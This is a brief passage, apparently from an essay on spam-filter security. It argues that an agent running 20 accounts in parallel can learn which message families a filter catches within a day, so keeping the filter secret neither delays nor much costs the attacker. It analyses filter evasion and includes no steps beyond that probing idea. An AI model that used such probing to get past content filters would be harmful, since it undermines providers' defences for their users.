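But an agent can run 20 accounts at once and use each to send a message from a different family. It learns all 20 verdicts the next day, as soon as a spammer with the list would learn that a single message had got through, so secrecy no longer delays the attacker. If the provider closes the 15 accounts whose messages the filter caught, secrecy costs the attacker 15 dollars, at a dollar an account.
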